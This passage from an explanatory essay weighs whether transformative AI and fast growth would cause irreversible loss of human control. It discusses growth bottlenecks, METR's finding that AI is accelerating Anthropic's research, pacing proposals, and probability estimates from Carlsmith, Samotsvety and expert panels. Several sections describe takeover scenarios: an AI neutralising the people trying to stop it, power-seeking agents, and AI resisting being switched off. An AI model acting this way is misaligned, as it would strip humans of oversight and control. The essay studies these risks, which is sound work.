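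Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how tight the limit would be. Let f be the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, and let ρ be a negative number that is lower when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. If machines supply an unlimited amount of every other task, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). The natural logarithm of that factor, divided by ln 1.3, is the maximum number of years that growth could average 30 percent a year.

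| Share of tasks AI cannot do cheaply (f) | ρ | Output multiplies by | Longest period at 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 100 | 17.6 years |
| 10% | −2 | 32 | 13.2 years |
| 25% | −1 | 16 | 10.6 years |
| 25% | −2 | 8 | 7.9 years |

Bottlenecks therefore do not rule out explosive growth, but automation would have to happen faster to cause it. An eightfold rise over thirty years would be growth of about 7 percent a year, which China has exceeded for decades. The formula also overstates AI's potential effect by assuming unlimited machine labour. If AI added at most nine times the existing effort on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

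People may have deliberately kept some of the tasks that AI doesn't do. Erdil and Besiroglu consider that people might distrust AI and reserve the main decisions for themselves, in which case human decision-making becomes the bottleneck. The arithmetic still allows explosive growth with humans in charge. In the first row of the table, output could rise a hundredfold while people kept a tenth of all tasks, including every important decision.

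It also shows why that arrangement might not last. With ρ at −1, cutting the share of tasks that people keep from 10 to 5 percent would raise output from 100 to 400 times its original level. The pressure to automate would therefore be greatest for the last decisions people still made, because those would be the most profitable to hand over.

### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the economy will change over decades, however quickly AI models improve. They separate three steps: researchers invent methods, such as the large language model; companies turn these methods into products; and people and firms adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Each step has its own speed limit, and AI affects the economy only after the last.

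Electric power took decades to spread through American factories. Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920. A factory built around one large steam engine gained little from replacing it with one large electric motor. The gains came when owners redesigned their buildings so that each machine could have its own motor.

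Narayanan and Kapoor restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must still go through clinical trials that take years. They treat this as a starting point for asking whether people could make the trials faster without making them less safe.

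This argument is strong for the average speed of the economy but weaker for the speed of particular errors. Medical regulators hold back every new drug until its maker has tested it, but a company can usually give an AI agent access to its computer systems without outside approval. AI could therefore spread slowly overall but very quickly where no such approval is required.

Current statistics fit slow diffusion better than explosive growth. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and at the start of 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast a little over 3 percent for the year. AI revenue is growing much faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 was on pace to grow 8-fold in a year.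 But these companies started from very little, and even $200 billion a year would be less than 0.2 percent of world output.

### Twice as fast at one company

AI seems to be advancing faster, partly because it now does much of the research that improves it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who expect full automation of AI research to make AI harder for people to understand and control, and others who see little more than better software tools.

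The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimated speedup is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Different ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams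 Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If only methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much work from the researchers. Since ideas get harder to find, Cotra raises this to about ten, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally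 report.

Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, with a simple extrapolation reaching superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation may also suggest a limit. If researchers are working ten times as fast and their models are improving only twice as fast, something other than researchers' time is already limiting progress, even at a company with every reason to remove that limit. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

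Kapoor and colleagues doubt that results on well-specified tasks are good evidence about research as a whole. They see a widening gap between tasks that a program can grade and open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, and a different result would remove one of the main reasons to expect progress to stay gradual.

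For control, a delay in noticing that AI research has sped up may matter more than the exact size of the speedup. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of the same report that the true figure might exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

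Outsiders therefore received an independent estimate about a year after the acceleration began. By then, if METR is right, Anthropic's models had improved as much as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. But METR's access was new, and without it the public would have had only Anthropic's own account.

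### Slow losses and fast recoveries

People could lose control slowly. Suppose that each year AI systems take over 2 percent of the important decisions people still make. People would lose half of these decisions in about 34 years and 87 percent in a century, and no single year would look like an emergency. Legislators would have plenty of time to act, but they might never have a reason to if each step made their country richer. This is how Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to work. A slow loss would still be easier to prevent than a fast one, because people would have more time to organise the kind of resistance that Jedlička describes.

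People can sometimes correct even fast changes. The American economy grew by more than 60 percent between 1940 and 1943, as the government had car factories make tanks and aircraft instead of civilian cars. Voters still elected a new Congress in 1942 and a president in 1944. The government undid most of the changes soon after the war, cutting the armed forces from about 12 million people to under 2 million by 1947. People kept control during this growth because officials who answered to voters directed it and the factories could not run without workers.

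People can correct some errors even when there is no time to deliberate, if they have planned ahead. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A rule built into one futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to rise. Regulators needed almost five months to publish an explanation. The rule worked because its designers had foreseen a sudden fall in prices and had an obvious remedy in pausing trading. Nobody can write such a rule for an error they haven't imagined, and stopping faulty systems would be a poor remedy once hospitals and power grids depended on them.

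### Losing control before growth arrives

In December 2020, Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return could come before growth speeds up, which gives a different reason to doubt the premise. If he is right, people could run out of time to correct the change while economic figures still looked ordinary.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI system that wanted control might at first only have to neutralise the small group of people trying to stop it. For instance, if a faulty safety method had produced the system, it could support the respected experts who already believed that the method worked. Humans could also lose control without the AI being an agent. A company or government that dismissed the risks could use AI to win the argument against its critics, or persuasive AI could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do. In another scenario, rival powers keep their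 best AI for themselves, so it changes the balance of power without changing the economy.

The European conquests are Kokotajlo's main precedent. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output did not begin to rise steeply until about 1850, so anyone in Mexico or Java who relied on growth figures to detect an important change would have noticed it far too late.

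In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader replied that growth was already picking up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country would be a better measure than world output, but thought most of the argument would still hold. Another objection was that AI could be useful in many more ways than it could be dangerous, so the economy should speed up somewhat before the danger arrives. Kokotajlo answered that speeding up the economy might require automating about 30 percent of human tasks, and that AI able to do that much could probably also do what one of the dangerous routes requires.

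These replies show that the order of events is uncertain, but they give no reason to think that the point of no return will probably come first. They also show that a loss of control may not require a transformation, at least if transformation is measured by economic growth. However, AI with the abilities in Karnofsky's detailed definition might count as transformative before anyone used it widely.

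Kokotajlo proposes instead watching things such as whether smaller failures come early enough to learn from, how many different developers and kinds of AI there are, and how widely people understand the danger. These all affect whether people could notice and repair an error. The Hugging Face attack was a smaller failure that came early enough to learn from, and it happened while the world economy was growing at its usual pace.

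### Attempts to slow down

People can also try to control how fast the change happens. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace, and at the end of November he outlined possible legislation.

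Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping AI development. He considers a stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Under the limit on self-improvement, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

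A fixed wait would matter most if progress were accelerating. Suppose each generation of models took half as long to build as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3. Without a wait, any number of generations could follow within two years. A 90-day wait would add little to the first generation's 12 months, but it would limit each company to about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Whether 90 days is enough depends on how quickly evaluators could find a serious fault in a model more capable than any they had tested.

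According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year over policy towards China and open-source AI. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wants light rules that deal with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Londono also notes that any stricter law would have to survive a presidential veto.

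Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that by September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, however, and the Congress that takes office in January 2027 will sit for two years. If METR's estimate holds and the pace rises no further, Anthropic's models will improve as much in those two years as they would previously have improved in four.

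Governments have rarely managed to hold back a valuable technology for long. Britain banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers and emigrants evaded the bans from the 1780s until the government repealed them in the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the regulation of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of weapons without stopping it. But they are asking whether regulation could prevent explosive growth for decades, while correcting errors might need a delay of only months at the right moment. The few companies that train the most advanced models are also easier to monitor than smugglers were.

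The alternative is to speed up the response. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing AI can provide valuable time, but they object to making the slowdown an end in itself, and they want institutions to reform to cope with faster change. Regulators have acted quickly before. The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, because companies overlapped the stages of their trials and began manufacturing before the results were in. Governments had paid for much of the work, and officials made it their first priority during an obvious emergency. Officials would have much less reason to hurry if an AI error stayed hidden for a year or made its victims richer at first.

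## How the premises combine into a probability

Every premise that might link economic transformation to loss of control is uncertain, so estimating the likelihood of that loss means combining several probabilities. *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt, though it covers only a takeover by AI systems. It divides the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

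| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI agents that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, and that understand what power is good for | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
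| Some agents in use do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

The combined probability is about 5 percent. The two premises that Carlsmith put at 40 percent lower it most. He gave one that figure because he was unsure how much harder safe agents would be to build, and the other because he thought people might still recover after a trillion dollars of damage. In May 2022 he raised the combined probability to more than 10 percent, without publishing new figures for the separate premises.

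### Granting the first two premises

Someone who already expects AI to transform the economy may grant the first two premises, that capable agents are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them. The probabilities of the other four then multiply to 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 percent. The 0.95 is the probability that losing control would be a disaster if it happened, and leaving it out hardly changes the result. The figure must be higher after the 2022 revision, and would be above 19 percent if Carlsmith's first two probabilities stayed the same.

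This is still not the probability of losing control given transformative AI, because AI could transform the economy without being the kind of agent Carlsmith describes. He gave the second premise a 20 percent chance of being false mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work instead. Let T again be the transformation and L the irreversible loss, and let A mean that people come to rely on powerful agents. Then

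P(L | T) = P(A | T) × P(L | T and A) + P(not A | T) × P(L | T and not A)

Carlsmith's 10 percent is at best an estimate of one of these four terms, the chance of loss given both transformation and agents. If transformation brings such agents 80 percent of the time, they contribute 8 percentage points to the total. The last term covers all the dangers that don't involve such agents, such as a small group seizing power with obedient AI, which Carlsmith deliberately set aside. His figure is also lower because, as he notes, it excludes takeovers after 2070.

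### Why multiplying can mislead

People are reluctant to call any step of an argument nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the final probability. Someone who never goes above 90 percent cannot give a six-step argument more than 53 percent, or a twenty-step argument more than 12 percent, however strong the evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. To guard against it, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. The agreement is weak reassurance, because he had tried to keep the two versions consistent. But he is right that short arguments have the opposite fault, since someone answering a single question such as "Will AI take over?" can easily overlook how many separate things have to go wrong.

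The probabilities of separate routes to the same outcome add up, so an estimate for one route is only a minimum for the total. Carlsmith says his figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit his premises, such as someone releasing a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

The premises also affect one another. When AI advances quickly, developers have less time to find misaligned goals and everyone else has less time to correct the results. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But he warns that people find it hard to fully imagine this, and may treat the steps as more independent than they are.

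As an invented example, suppose that AI has transformed the economy, and that there is a 40 percent chance that its most powerful systems are misaligned agents and a 25 percent chance that people could not correct such systems in time. Multiplying the two gives a 10 percent chance of a takeover.

Suppose those figures are averages over two equally likely cases. If the change is fast, the chances are 60 and 40 percent, and if it is slow, they are 20 and 10 percent. The chance of a takeover is then 24 percent in the fast case and 2 percent in the slow one, for an average of 13 percent. The first answer was too low because misaligned systems are more likely in the fast case, when people are also less likely to correct them.

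The final addition is a 5 percent chance that a few people use obedient AI to take permanent control. If the two outcomes can't both happen, the total is 18 percent, nearly double the original answer. Completely solving alignment would remove 13 of those percentage points but leave the other 5, and might even increase them, since a small group planning a coup needs obedient AI.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that estimates like Carlsmith's are too high because, when people are unsure of each premise by a factor of ten or more, a few very pessimistic combinations can dominate the average. Bates prefers a best estimate of about 1.6 percent, and thinks it more likely than not that the risk in our world is below 3 percent. These figures are useful, but they describe a typical level of risk, while the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average of the possible levels. If the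 risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.2 percent, the typical level (the geometric mean) is about 2 percent, but the chance of catastrophe is 10.1 percent.

### What forecasters and researchers expect

Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, came closest to estimating the chance of disaster given transformation. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38 percent if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. It defined artificial general intelligence economically, as AI that changes the world as profoundly as cheap machine substitutes for all human labour would.

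The eleven forecasters' answers ranged from 4 to 98 percent. The figure for the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining was 23 percent. Most of the eleven had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report, so their estimate is not independent of his argument.

The same group gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and an 81 percent chance of transformative AI by then. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about a 31 percent chance of takeover if transformative AI is developed by 2100. The newsletter Future Matters attributes roughly four fifths of the group's overall AI risk to takeover.

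AI researchers have given lower figures. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question was not conditional on AI transforming the economy, so estimates that assumed this could be higher.

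Another question in the survey was conditional on AI outperforming humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome under that condition. This figure is a share of respondents and is unrelated to Samotsvety's 38 percent probability.

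Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that seemingly minor wording choices change the answers, and says AI Impacts therefore keeps several versions of its questions. Answers depend even more on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question before anyone had spoken, the mean answer was 50.5 percent.

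The most useful recent forecasts of the transformation itself come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the views of the institute's regular panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. On average, the experts gave a 24 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. The two add up to a 35 percent chance of a transformation on the scale Karnofsky had in mind.

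A few weeks later the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's estimates for two cases, one where by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant and one where by then it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work.

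| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts therefore think rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely, but still unlikely. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. However, they were forecasting deaths, and mass deaths and loss of control can each happen without the other. On a question closer to political control, they saw roughly a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid. That is high, but such a change need not be permanent. The panel answered before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so its members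 might now think rapid progress more likely.

Headlines about AI catastrophe often concern events much smaller than an irreversible loss of human control. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results within five years. The number falls to 5 if people take practical precautions, according to University of Queensland (2026). But the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures.

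*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models answered 10% to the 2023 survey question. Because such models learn from what people write, this is probably better evidence about human opinion than about the risk.

Carlsmith's later premises, Samotsvety's forecast and the panel's rapid case all assume something close to transformative AI and give probabilities well below one half. They support the claim that transformative AI makes loss of control more likely, but not that it makes it probable. Some prominent people do think it is probable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates from below 0.01 percent (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

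### Does explosive growth require a takeover?

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build the addition of routes into their formula. They define transformative AI more strictly than Karnofsky did, as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Once such AI exists, they put the probability of doom (extinction or permanent disempowerment) at

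p₂p₃ + p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₂ is the chance that AI takes over the main decisions and people can no longer interfere, p₃ is the chance that this AI is misaligned, and p₄ is the chance that AI with good goals at first cannot correct them when they later turn out to be wrong. If all three are one half, the first route contributes 25 percent and the second 12.5 percent, for a total of 37.5 percent.

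The chance of losing control is p₂, or 50 percent, which is higher than the chance of doom. The difference is the 12.5 percent of cases in which AI takes control and continues to rule well. Growiec and Prettner call this "cornucopia" and count it as the best outcome, though it closely resembles the good government that nobody can dismiss. Estimates of doom therefore leave out cases in which people lose control but fare well.

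Growiec and Prettner also argue that growth can become explosive only if AI takes over, because people's slowness holds back everything else as long as they make the top decisions in business, politics and war. If this is right, explosive growth entails loss of control, and anyone who defines transformative AI by its growth rate, as Cotra did, can infer the second line of the bare argument directly from the first.

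But their result concerns only long-run growth, and output may rise enormously before a bottleneck stops growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that explosive growth could last up to 17 years while people still did a tenth of all tasks.

Handing over decisions is also different from losing the power to take them back. A veto that owners or voters rarely use takes almost no time. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to erode such powers and AI to resist being switched off. They could be right, but the growth model does not establish these premises about competition and alignment.

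### How much risk would be worth taking?

Growiec and Prettner decline to predict the probability of doom. Instead they ask how much risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in exchange for faster growth. The planner values consumption C at

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where a higher θ means that extra wealth adds less to welfare. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C and welfare can rise without limit. When θ is above 1, welfare can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), so even fantastic riches are worth only so much.

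Suppose AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year. With θ at 1, the planner would accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. With θ at 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit falls to 0.28 percent, and with θ at 2 it is about one in 87,000. They advise caution about these results because economists usually estimate θ from how individuals spend and save, and those choices may be a poor guide to gambles with the whole species.

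Even the planner who would take the 45 percent gamble would give up a great deal for a safer one. Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, calculates that with θ at 1, society should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The potential benefits are also large. The gains forecast under rapid progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* include a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

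### What the numbers are worth

Sceptics doubt that any of these probabilities carry much information, and some of the best evidence for their view comes from the forecasters. Carlsmith says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. When he enters low and high values for every premise, the combined probability ranges from 0.1 to 40 percent. He adds that most of his friends and colleagues already worry about AI. Eli Lifland, the member of Samotsvety who published its forecasts, gives surveys of AI experts little weight because he thinks most experts have incoherent views on the subject. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on events that have never happened, and Growiec and Prettner note that forecasters can safely predict survival because nobody will be left to judge the forecast if it is wrong.

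People can also agree on the total probability while disagreeing about the premises. In one illustration, Growiec and Prettner reach about 20 percent by giving every step even odds. In another, where transformative AI is certain but has only a 30 percent chance of taking over, they reach about the same total. People who held these two views might want quite different policies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts. According to Growiec and Prettner's summary, the survey found one camp that regards AI as a controllable tool and another that regards it as an uncontrollable agent. The camps disagree about particular premises, and averaging their answers doesn't settle that disagreement.

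Carlsmith replies that people who refuse to give numbers still act on guesses. A government that spends nothing on preventing a takeover, for example, is betting that the risk is small. Phrases such as "significant risk" also let people agree while meaning different things. If the third premise is given 40 percent, a critic can say that it should be 10 percent and explain why. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also defends subjective estimates as a guide to priorities.

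Many decisions do not require an accurate probability estimate. Future Matters describes work by Gregory Lewis showing that society already takes one-in-a-million risks seriously, for example in aviation safety and asteroid defence. By that standard, the case for spending on prevention is the same whether the chance of losing control is 2 percent or 40 percent. The decision to give up the benefits of transformative AI altogether is much more sensitive to the estimate, and Growiec and Prettner's planner model shows that it depends as much on how one values wealth against survival.

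The panel's comparisons between scenarios are probably more reliable than its absolute estimates. If the experts are too gloomy about everything, their estimates of 10 percent under rapid progress and 2 percent under slow progress are both too high, but the ratio between them may be roughly right. Someone deciding whether to slow AI down would most want to know that ratio.
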